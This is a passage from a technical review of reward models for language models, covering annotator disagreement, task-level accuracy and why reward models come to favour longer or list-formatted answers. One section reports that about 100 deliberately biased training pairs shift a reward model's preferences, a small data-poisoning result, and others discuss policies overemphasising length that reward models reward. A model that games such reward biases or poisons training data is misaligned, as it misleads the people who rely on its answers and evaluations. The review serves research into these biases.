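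The average for standard models is also somewhat unreliable. It includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics that is unlikely to judge poems well. AceMath's English scores are identical to those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out both models' English scores raises the average to 54.7%.

Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but in English the chosen texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. A judge that favors long texts could still gain an advantage, but we can't tell how large without knowing how often the longer text is the chosen one.

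The standard models' scores range from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres, but both extremes come from Chinese poetry, which seems to have only 11 test pairs. Nearly all the scores there match a whole number of correct answers out of 11 (18.2% is two and 81.8% is nine). In the five larger English genres, RM-Mistral's scores span 10 points and those of Skywork's 8B model span 12. The best generative model's scores vary more, from 73% on humorous writing to 91% on non-fiction, and that gap is hard to attribute to chance with samples of this size.

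Taste may not put a low limit on accuracy. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) found that reward models can learn to predict it much better. They paired stories that people had posted on Reddit in reply to the same writing prompt, and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner. The winner had to have a clear lead and a later posting date, so that it hadn't won by being visible for longer. The longer story won 65% of these pairs. The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, so always picking the longer story would be right only about 50% of the time.

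After training on 43,827 such pairs, the best standard reward model matched the upvotes on 78% of 2,480 newer pairs. A generative model trained to name the winner directly did about as well. Training it to write out its reasoning first lowered accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what the work of Ying and colleagues suggests. Among chatbots without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 73%, while small open models scored 58% to 66%.

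A task can lack a right answer and still have preferences that a model can learn, but what it learns may be narrow. When Fein, Russo and colleagues tested their best model on five other sets of writing comparisons, mostly with text written or edited by language models, it scored between 47% and 67%. They also had the reward model rank new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked crowd-workers to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. The workers preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. Much of the 78% accuracy probably reflects the tastes of Reddit's readers. Standard reward models' poor results on WritingPreferenceBench may likewise be due more to training data with few judgments of this kind than to creative writing itself.

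### How often annotators disagree

Disagreement among annotators puts a ceiling on accuracy. When the label is one person's opinion and two people agree on a share a of the pairs, the best possible accuracy lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Where it falls depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) compiles agreement rates for summaries and for dialogue (open-ended conversation with an assistant). The table adds the rates from RMB and the ceilings calculated from the formula.

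| Answers judged | Agreement between people | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, English | 63% | 63–75% |
| Summaries, Spanish | 67% | 67–79% |
| Dialogue, first dataset | 63% | 63–75% |
| Dialogue, second dataset | 66% | 66–78% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |

A reward model that matches individual annotators on 70% of English summaries may have almost no room to improve, while one with the same accuracy on harmlessness would have room to improve by at least 16 percentage points.

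Disagreement doesn't limit accuracy on RMB in quite this way, because GPT-4 produced the labels and the 70% is agreement among the students who checked them. A reward model can agree with GPT-4 more often than that, and several do on more than 80% of pairs. So 70% isn't an upper limit on RMB accuracy, and exceeding it doesn't mean that a model judges better than people.

RMB also has a result that runs against this explanation. Reward models average 70.4% on harmlessness and 75.1% on helpfulness, even though people agree far more about harmlessness. These averages leave out two models whose harmlessness scores on pairs and on lists are identical, which is apparently an error. Zhou and colleagues note that chatbots used as judges sometimes stay neutral on harmful requests because of their own safety rules. That can't be the whole reason, since six of the eight standard reward models also do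 worse on harmlessness.

Disagreement is hard to separate from difficulty. Zhou and colleagues had two large language models each judge every pair ten times, and measured how consistently the 20 judgments favoured one answer. Human annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time on pairs where fewer than 70% of the models' judgments agreed, and 79% of the time where more than 90% did. Pairs that models judge inconsistently tend to divide people too, and often have similar scores. The hard translations probably involve both difficulty and disagreement, because another translator might well have reversed some of the close ratings.

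Few papers compare agreement across tasks. RMB reports only one agreement figure for all 12 helpfulness tasks combined, and the figures for HelpSteer3-Preference leave out the most contentious judgments.

### Skills particular to a task

If a task needs a separate skill, reward models should rank in a different order on it than on tasks that draw on the same ability. On RMB, the order changes somewhat more for code and translation than for the other helpfulness tasks. When models are ranked by pairwise accuracy, the rank correlation between two tasks averages 0.83 among brainstorming, the two kinds of question answering, summarisation and rewriting. Code and translation correlate with the other tasks at about 0.77 on average.

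That difference is small, but five weak models come last or nearly last on every task, which makes the tasks look more alike than they are. Without those models, brainstorming still correlates at 0.85 with open question answering, but only at about 0.5 with code, translation and summarisation. Strong reward models seem to have different specialities, and not only in code and translation. With 14 models, these correlations are rough.

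Rankings are little help in explaining why one task has a higher average than another. If every model lost ten points on rewriting, their order and the correlation would stay the same.

Gureja and colleagues tested how language affects accuracy by machine-translating the RewardBench pairs into 23 languages and removing or correcting faulty translations. The comparison in each pair stayed largely the same, so a drop in accuracy mostly reflects the change of language. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 points for generative reward models and more than 8 for standard ones. Part of the drop comes from translation quality, since better machine translation raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

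The loss also depended on the task. It averaged about 6 points on chat and about 2 on reasoning, where answers are right or wrong, among the ten best models. One standard model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, lost 21 points on chat and 7 on reasoning, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2 on chat. A benchmark that included other languages could therefore make chat look much harder than reasoning for one reward model but not for another.

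### What a simple rule already achieves

Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and tested them in others, for summarisation and for dialogue. They also measured the accuracy of simple rules. People had marked each summary as good or bad, so one rule always predicts the more common mark, and a second predicts the mark from length alone, using a cutoff chosen on the training data. For dialogue, where people had ranked the answers, the length rule always picks the longer answer or always the shorter one, whichever was more accurate on the training data.

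| Task and language | Reward model | Most common mark | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, German | 71.0 | 52.9 | 56.6 |
| Summaries, English | 67.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Summaries, Spanish | 72.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Summaries, Russian | 65.7 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Summaries, Turkish | 73.2 | 56.2 | 55.2 |
| Summaries, Vietnamese | 71.3 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Dialogue, English | 68.4 | – | 66.1 |
| Dialogue, Spanish | 67.8 | – | 68.1 |
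| Dialogue, Russian | 64.4 | – | 71.1 |

The reward models average 70% accuracy on summaries and 67% on dialogue, but their advantage over simple rules differs much more between the two tasks. On summaries, they beat the length rule by about 10 points on average, and in most languages the length rule is no more accurate than always guessing the most common mark. On dialogue, the length rule is slightly more accurate than the reward models. Even within summarisation, the Vietnamese model's 71.3% is only 3 points above the simple rules, while the German model's 71.0% is 14 points above.

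The dialogue models may have learned more than length, even though they were less accurate than the length rule. They agreed with the rule on 72.6% of pairs, which is more than the 56.6% expected from their accuracies alone but far from all of them. They were also of some use. When the English model picked the best of 64 English answers, people preferred its pick to an ordinary answer 67.6% of the time, though this result comes from only 100 comparisons.

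The tests across languages also show that accuracy depends heavily on training data. On Russian dialogue, a reward model trained on Russian got 64.4%, while models trained on English and Spanish got 76.3% and 77.0%. The Russian model had 2,627 training pairs and the English one had 22,076. The Russian test has only 135 pairs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a lack of Russian training examples explains it better than any difficulty specific to Russian conversation. On summaries, models lost about 3.5 points on average when tested in a language they hadn't trained on, so most of what they had learned carried over.

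### Which explanation fits which task

For code, accuracy depends most on which response pairs the benchmark uses, since the same reward models score high on RMB and near chance on PPE. A separate coding skill may help explain why the models' rankings change, but not why the same model scores so differently on the two benchmarks.

Accuracy on translation also depends mainly on how close the two translations are in quality. A reward model's command of the languages probably matters too, but the results by translation direction don't separate its effect from that of differences in the pairs of translations.

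The results on creative writing are consistent with a mismatch between the data reward models were trained on and what a particular group of readers likes. The lack of a right answer makes such a mismatch more likely, but the lack of a right answer doesn't by itself keep accuracy near 50%.

The case that annotator disagreement limits accuracy is strongest for summarisation. A reward model with 67% accuracy on English summaries could be at the ceiling set by disagreement or up to eight points below it. Disagreement sets a similar limit for dialogue, but the scores there are even harder to interpret because the length rule is also highly accurate.

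For brainstorming, rewriting and question answering, no comparable experiment shows which explanation is right. Their differences in accuracy on RMB are mostly within sampling error, so there may be little to explain. If a gap is real, the first things to check are how much the answers differed in quality and how often the longer one was preferred.

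## When do people prefer a longer answer?

In summarisation, question answering, advice and general conversation, people choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter, usually by a modest margin. The margin depends on how short the answers were to begin with and on what the annotators had to judge. A reward model that matched people perfectly would therefore score longer answers slightly higher on average, by an amount that differs between tasks. It is less clear whether a reward model should copy all of that preference, because some of it may come from annotators who take length as a sign of quality.

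### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

Stiennon and colleagues knew that length could distort their comparisons. They used only Reddit posts whose authors had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They also gave labelers a list of six qualities in rough order of importance, with conciseness fifth. Their models still learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit authors had, because labelers preferred longer ones.

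To estimate how much of the policies' success came from length, they fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. Write q for the strength of each source of summaries, which can be a policy or the human authors:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ · log(length of A / length of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for length. The regression uses the two sources in each comparison, the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths, and the labeler's choice. If one source keeps winning even when its summaries aren't longer than the others, its fitted q is higher. If the longer summary tends to win whichever source wrote it, the fitted γ is higher. Setting the log ratio to zero while keeping the fitted values then gives the rate at which A would beat B if their summaries were equally long.

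For example, suppose γ is 1, A's summaries are 25% longer than B's, and A would win 65% of the time at equal length. Odds of 65 to 35 are 1.86 to 1. The extra length multiplies them by 1.25, to 2.32 to 1, so A wins 70% of the time. Under the regression, five points of that win rate come from length. In the actual results, controlling for length also lowered the policies' win rates against the human-written summaries by about five points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over a policy of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

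The length-adjusted estimate is for summaries that the policy never wrote. A policy forced to write shorter summaries would have to leave something out. Labelers had rated these policies' summaries as better, especially in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information they included. If the extra words carried that information, adjusting for length also subtracts some real quality.

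The editing experiment described earlier suggests that people often prefer a longer summary when the original is very short. About three quarters of the labelers' improvements made the summary longer, judging by the reported averages, and other people preferred the lengthened version to the original 89% of the time.

Length alone is still a weak guide to which summary people prefer. When two summaries came from the same policy, an individual labeler chose the longer one only 54% to 57% of the time.

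Labelers rated each news article summary from 1 to 7, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much the rating rose with every 100 extra characters. The table shows six of their ten sources.

| Source of the summaries | Average length (characters) | Average rating | Gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model with no summary training | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| 1.3B policy, human feedback on Reddit posts | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
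| 6.7B policy, human feedback on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B model trained to imitate news summaries | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

Ratings rose with length for summaries from every source, but far more for some than for others. They rose most for the two policies trained on human feedback. The untrained model wrote even shorter summaries than these policies, but its ratings rose much less with length, so brevity alone doesn't explain the difference. A reward model that added a fixed bonus per word would fit these ratings poorly.

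The last two rows also show how hard it is to separate length from content. Labelers rated the first three sentences of an article 0.69 points higher than the reference summary, but only 0.14 points higher after a regression adjustment to equal length, so length seems to explain most of the gap. But Stiennon and colleagues also read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers preferred the three sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not, so the labelers had good reasons for those choices.

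In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these comparisons to see which properties of a summary are associated with winning. They sorted summaries into four equal groups by length and also recorded properties such as fluency, invented facts and whether the summary kept the purpose of the post. For each pair, they excluded the properties both summaries shared, then counted each remaining property of the winner as beating each remaining property of the loser. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strength of each property.

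Labelers disliked summaries of Reddit posts that were too short, but beyond a certain point they cared little about extra length. A model of their preferences gives each property of a summary a strength, and a property's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. The longest quarter of summaries had a strength of 0.0335, the next longest 0.0320 and the shortest 0.0139. The second-longest group would therefore beat the shortest about 70% of the time, while the longest would beat the second-longest only 51% of the time. Keeping the post's purpose had a strength of 0.0742, more than twice that of any length group. For news, Hu and colleagues found a clearer preference for long summaries, which they attributed to the extra detail about the story.

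### Asking for the best use of a given length

Many of the same labelers later worked on summaries of novels, under a different instruction. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise short passages and then summarise those summaries, until it had covered the whole book. They asked labelers to judge how good each summary was for its length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, labelers were to imagine that each had been written to a token limit of that size, and to pick the one that used its limit better.

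This instruction was partly meant to keep the policy from always writing the longest summary allowed. They report that length then had an insignificant effect on quality, so they did not need to correct for it afterwards, but they don't give a figure. Other things also changed between the two projects. The texts were passages of fiction, the length limits were higher (128 to 384 tokens), and the guidelines penalised gratuitous detail as well as omissions. The comparison suggests that trained annotators can set length aside when asked to, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

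Labels collected under the budget instruction can teach a reward model which of two summaries uses its space better, but not whether a reader would prefer 100 tokens or 200. Someone else has to choose the length. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues set hard limits for each level of summary. No single limit would suit a chatbot that answers every sort of request.

### How length compares with other reasons for a choice

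Length matters to people in different degrees on different tasks. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared three: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful responses on a Reddit forum about academic life, and answers to questions with reference documents. For each property of an answer, such as its length or number of facts, they calculated a factor score:

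factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer has more of the property, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. If people prefer the longer answer in 63 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 37, the score for length is 0.26. A score of 1 means they always prefer the longer answer, and −1 means they always prefer the shorter one.

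They calculated the same scores for language models in two roles. As judges, the models chose between the answers that people had compared. As writers, they produced five answers to each request, meant to deserve marks from 1 to 5, and a higher mark counted as a preference. These are the scores for length:

| Task | People | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 1.5 as judge | GPT-4o as writer | Gemini 1.5 as writer |
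|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.257 | 0.386 | 0.450 | 0.976 | 0.904 |
| Helpful responses | 0.151 | 0.072 | 0.058 | 0.964 | 0.918 |
| Question answering from documents | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.129 | 0.965 | 0.965 |

Excluding ties, humans scored the longer answer higher in about 63% of pairs in summarisation, 58% in helpful responses and 55% in question answering. The summarisation figure is higher than the 54% to 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found for pairs from a single policy. Part of the difference is probably because better summarisers also wrote longer summaries, so length looks more attractive in a dataset that mixes strong and weak summarisers.

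In all three tasks, at least one factor mattered more than length. For summaries, people put most weight on whether the summary matched the post's intent (0.596) and its level of formality (0.594), and length came fifth of ten factors. For helpful responses and question answering, they put most weight on whether the response addressed the question (0.248 and 0.362, respectively). Length came second in question answering, but far behind.

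In Oh and colleagues' data, people leaned toward longer answers in every task. The paper describes the models' emphasis on length as contrary to human preferences, but the difference is one of degree. The models' scores when writing answers may also be inflated, because writing a very short answer is an easy way to produce one that deserves a 1. When the same models judged answers, the weight they gave length was much closer to the weight people gave it. On summaries, the tested reward models' ranking of the factors was also closer to people's than that of the policies trained with them. A policy can therefore overemphasize length even if its reward model ranks the factors roughly as people do.

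### What people ask for and what they reward

The largest study of how people differ in this preference uses PRISM, a public dataset of conversations from late 2023. Participants first rated how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, including factuality, fluency, safety and helpfulness. The survey didn't mention length. Participants then held several conversations. In each one, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100.

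Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. They compared answers within a conversation, so neither the request nor the person could explain a difference. They also controlled for the language model, the answer's position on the screen and eleven other features of the text. Length had the strongest association with the score, with an increase of one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) going with 5.6 more points. Relevance to the request came next at 3.7, and lists and headings added 1.9. The effect of length was noticeable but far from decisive, since the best and worst answers in a conversation typically differed by 52 points.

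The association between answer length and preference was stronger when the participant's message was long and when the topic was controversial. It was weaker (1.8 points) later in the conversation, when participants chose between two answers from the same model.

Participants' written requests about length also mostly favored longer answers. In their comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Chen and colleagues found these requests with text rules that missed roughly four in five, so the true shares are probably higher and the ratio between them is uncertain. The answers were also short by today's standards, with a median of 57 words, so people who wanted longer ones may well want fewer than 800 words.

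The weight participants gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, after adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants gave higher scores to shorter answers, other things being equal. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their survey rankings of the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length.

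So a reward model trained on everyone's choices learns an average that is wrong for some users. Improving on that average would be hard with the data Chen and colleagues had. A median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate individual weights reliably, and the most useful personal information raised the accuracy of predicted choices by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

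Chatbot Arena's votes cover longer answers and a wider range of requests. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's ranking, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries. Its measure of length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

followed by a normalisation that makes the coefficients of different features comparable. The division means that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

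In LMSYS's analysis, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one unit of the normalised length difference would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists came from people preferring the longer answers that contain them.

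Controlling for length and formatting changed some models' ranks substantially. Overall, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. The post gives coefficients only for all votes combined, and the rank changes alone don't show whether voters on hard prompts cared more or less about length.

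Controls of this kind have since become common. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to an AI judge's choices, and Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard of human votes that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. These controls don't establish what causes the votes. LMSYS notes that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case the regression attributes part of the explanation's value to length. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to emotional tone, also warns that the analysis is observational.

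### Rewriting, translation and brainstorming

None of these studies reports separate results for rewriting, translation or brainstorming, though PRISM and Chatbot Arena may include such requests.

The results above give some reason to expect differences between tasks. A translation has to convey what the source text contains, so a much longer or shorter version has probably added or dropped something. A rewriting request often indicates the preferred length, as when someone asks for a shorter email. A brainstorming answer can grow by adding ideas, which readers may welcome until they start to repeat. These are guesses, but they are better than assuming that the 63% from Reddit summaries applies to these tasks.

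### Do people want the detail, or take length for quality?

People may prefer longer answers because they contain things people want, such as more facts, fuller coverage or a clearer explanation. A reward model that favours longer answers for those reasons is working as intended, and a correction that removes all influence of length would make it worse. Another possible explanation is that annotators can't or don't check everything they read, and a long answer looks more thorough than it is. A reward model trained on their choices then learns to make the same mistake.

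For short answers, the evidence better supports the first reading. Labelers who edited summaries mostly added to them, and the review of news comparisons found real omissions. PRISM participants asked in their own words for more detail, and those who asked for less had a weaker preference for longer answers. Mistaking length for quality would not obviously produce that last pattern.

The second reading has support too. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as more "factual and informative". More text can make an answer more informative, but it doesn't make it more factual, and the survey asked about both in one item. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found a worrying bias in how they rated answers with factual errors. Judges who overlook errors must be relying on something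 else. That could be length, which is easy to see, but the finding doesn't show that length misled them.

Both readings could be right about different parts of the same preference, and more regressions on existing votes won't separate them. That would take an experiment that deliberately changes the length of an answer, which is why LMSYS proposed randomised trials. One could write two longer versions of the same answer, equal in length, one adding useful, correct detail and the other adding repetition and filler. Under both readings, people should prefer the detailed version to the original, but only under the second should they also prefer the padded one. The padded mathematics solutions described earlier were a similar test of reward models, and showing such pairs to people would reveal how much of the models' behaviour is inherited from human preferences.

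A second experiment could give some annotators a checked list of each answer's claims and have others only skim the answers. If both groups favour longer answers equally, they probably want the detail. If the group with the list favours them less, part of the preference came from not checking. The experiment could also measure outcomes after people choose, such as whether readers of the longer answer solve their problem better and how much time they spend on it. A paid annotator may not mind an extra minute of reading, but a user who wanted a quick answer might.

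## How does a reward model come to rely on length?

A reward model's preference for length starts with its training labels, which favour the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one. Its scores then follow length more closely than the labels alone would explain, because almost every preference pair differs in length and a network can detect that difference easily. Differences in quality, such as a missing fact, are rarer and harder to detect. If a model learns little else, its scores will mostly follow length, however small the imbalance in the labels.

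### An early sign in edited summaries

An early sign of this came in 2020 from the editing test by Stiennon and colleagues, in which labelers made small edits to improve summaries. The paper's appendix separates the edits that lengthened a summary from those that shortened it. The appendix's figures differ slightly from those in the main text.

| Effect of the edit | People prefer the edit | 1.3B model scores it higher | 6.7B model scores it higher | 1.3B model and person agree | 6.7B model and person agree |
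|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens the summary | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Shortens the summary | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% | 62.1% | 65.5% |

The larger model favoured lengthening edits about as often as people did, but it favoured shortening edits ten points less often than people did. This gap was nearly 13 points for the smaller model, so a fivefold increase in size narrowed it only a little.

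The close match on lengthening edits doesn't show that the model could tell good additions from bad ones. If the larger model and a person each favoured these edits at the rates in the table, but for unrelated reasons, they would agree 80.3% of the time (0.892 × 0.886 + 0.108 × 0.114). They actually agreed 80.2% of the time. On shortening edits, they agreed somewhat more often than the 58% that unrelated choices would give. The comparison is approximate because the agreement figures leave out cases where the person was uncertain.

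Stiennon and colleagues also compared a post's title, used as its summary, with the same title written twice. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher in 84.6% of cases, but the larger model did so in only 58.4%.

In ordinary comparisons, the larger reward model chose the longer summary only slightly more often than labelers did. When both summaries came from the 6.7B model trained only to imitate human summaries, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the reward model chose it 60.3% of the time. For summaries from the 1.3B imitation model, both chose the longer one about 54% of the time.

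### A weak pattern in the labels, a strong one in the scores

Singhal and colleagues found a much stronger correlation between length and score. The last column of this table shows the square of the within-prompt correlation. Among answers to the same prompt, this is roughly the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relation with length accounts for.

| Dataset | Always-longer rule | Reward model's accuracy | Within-prompt correlation | Share of variation |
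|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, human labels | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52% |
| StackExchange, upvotes | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 | 30% |
| Conversation, machine-made labels | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 45% |

If the imbalance in the labels were the whole explanation, the first dataset should have the weakest correlation. It has the strongest.

A simple calculation shows how that can happen. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would minimize its loss on the first dataset by scoring the longer answer ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 points higher, which gives that answer a 55.7% chance of being preferred. This bonus is small, but nothing else affects the scores, so they follow length almost perfectly. The correlation falls only as the model learns other things that affect the scores. On the first dataset, the real reward model was just six percentage points more accurate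 than always choosing the longer answer, so it had probably learned little besides length.

This explanation fits the third dataset less well. There the reward model was 17 points more accurate than the rule, but its scores still correlated strongly with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation nearly vanished on the first two datasets but stayed at 0.62 on the third. This may be because the better answers in that dataset came from a language model instructed to be helpful. The reward model may have learned to recognise answers that engage with the question, which tend to be longer, in which case part of the correlation reflects quality.

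The labels seem to determine whether a reward model prefers longer or shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons of which answer was more harmless, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length among answers to the same prompt. They point out that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

A lack of capacity doesn't appear to be the main problem. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than the standard ones with 7 billion.

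### Which training pairs the model learns

To see where the reliance on length came from, Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs. They trained each reward model for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded a pair's confidence after each one:

confidence = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

They discarded the first epoch as too noisy and averaged the rest. A confidence of zero means the model gives both answers the same score. A large positive value means it confidently agrees with the label, and a large negative value means it confidently disagrees.

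Most pairs stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little about them after several passes. The researchers grouped the pairs by confidence and calculated how often the longer answer was chosen in each group. That share rose steadily with confidence. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong, where it had scored the longer answer far higher. The pattern was clearest on the first dataset, which had the strongest correlation.

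Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer wins. Sorting pairs by confidence can't establish that on its own, because any model whose scores mostly follow length, for whatever reason, will be confidently right when the longer answer won and confidently wrong when it lost. Removing pairs and retraining is a better test. When the researchers dropped the large group of pairs with confidence near zero, a model trained on the rest showed the same pattern. But dropping the easy pairs from the conversation data didn't solve the problem either. The new model's confidence gathered even more tightly around zero, as it had on the first dataset.

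Training gives length an early advantage. Each pair pushes on the network in proportion to the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong answer. That probability starts at about 50% for every pair, so all pairs initially push about equally hard. In 100 pairs from the first dataset, about 56 push toward rewarding length and 44 push against it, a net push of 12. If four of the 100 pairs have one answer with a serious factual error, and that answer is always rejected, such errors predict the preferred answer far more reliably than length does, but their net push is only four. This simplified example assumes that both features are equally easy to detect, but in practice errors are much harder to detect than length.

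### Length in widely used preference data

The imbalance in length is common. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured the average length of preferred and rejected answers in four collections.

| Collection | Source of labels | Preferred (words) | Rejected (words) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | mixed | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | people | 192 | 160 | 20% |
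| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

GPT-4 labeled both the dataset with the largest difference and the one with the smallest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's difference is small because GPT-4 first rated each answer on four qualities, such as truthfulness and instruction following, instead of giving one overall verdict. But the answers in the two datasets also came from different models. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 language models with GPT-4's, and some of the difference there may arise because stronger models write more.

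A reward model does not necessarily exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 Chatbot Arena questions to make it wordier, then rewrite the wordy version to undo the change. They compared the two rewrites with each other because both had passed through GPT-4o, so its habits of style were less likely to decide the comparison.

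They tested four reward models trained on the same public collection, Skywork's, along with three chatbots used as judges. For each pair, three people also chose the better version, and the majority counted as the human preference. The study reports two measures:

- The skew is the share of pairs in which a model favours the version with more of the feature.
- The miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

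The models favoured the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, but people may favour some of those versions too. Miscalibration accounts for human preferences, and it averaged 39.4% across all five features.

Some of this disagreement comes from the small number of human judges. If 70% of people would favour the same version of a pair, a majority of three judges will pick the other version 21.6% of the time. A perfect reward model would then appear miscalibrated on about a fifth of such pairs. Some of the wordier answers also added information. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains specific advice about jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day.

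Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer used a list, that answer had won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it had won 54.4%. Yet miscalibration was only about 15% for lists, which both the reward models and people strongly favoured, and above 50% for jargon. The size of an imbalance in the labels therefore doesn't reliably show how far a reward model will depart from people's preferences, and the same was true in Singhal and colleagues' data.

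On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. On average, people slightly disliked the features that the models rewarded, so the models were not simply exaggerating a human preference. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, which compares the sizes of the correlations but ignores their signs. The result for length alone may differ from the average across the five features.

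### How few pairs can create a bias

Zhang and colleagues measured how much biased data a reward model needs to learn a preference for lists or bold text. They removed every pair from UltraFeedback in which either answer contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except for the format, and always labelled the formatted one as better. They tested the model on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. A model with no preference would favour the formatted answer about half the time.

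| Biased pairs added (share of the data) | Favours lists | Favours bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not tested |

The original collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. When trained without biased pairs, the model still slightly favoured bold text, although no training pair contained any. This preference may come from the reward model's underlying language model, but with 200 test pairs it is barely larger than the sampling error.

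So few pairs are enough because no other pairs contradict them. In a simple logistic model, the bonus for length stops growing once it matches the labels, at 0.23 points in the earlier example, because the pairs in which the shorter answer won lower it. When the answer with a list always wins, no pairs lower the bonus for lists, so it keeps growing for as long as training continues, however rare lists are.

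The result doesn't apply directly to length. Researchers can delete every pair with a list, but nearly all pairs differ in length, and thousands of ordinary pairs would outweigh a hundred biased ones. The experiment still shows that a feature can be rare in the training data and have a large effect on the scores. Researchers who check only the overall balance of a dataset could miss such a feature.

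### Pairs the model has not seen

A reward model in use scores answers that were not in its training data, so its behaviour on unfamiliar pairs matters most. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) separated the general rules that reward models learn from what they memorise about particular pairs. They used PRISM and a second dataset, Community Alignment, in which people chose among four answers from a single language model.

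For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets. Every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. All of one person's pairs stayed together, so a model couldn't learn about a missing pair from the same person's other choices. The measure, called counterfactual memorisation, is the difference between two averages:

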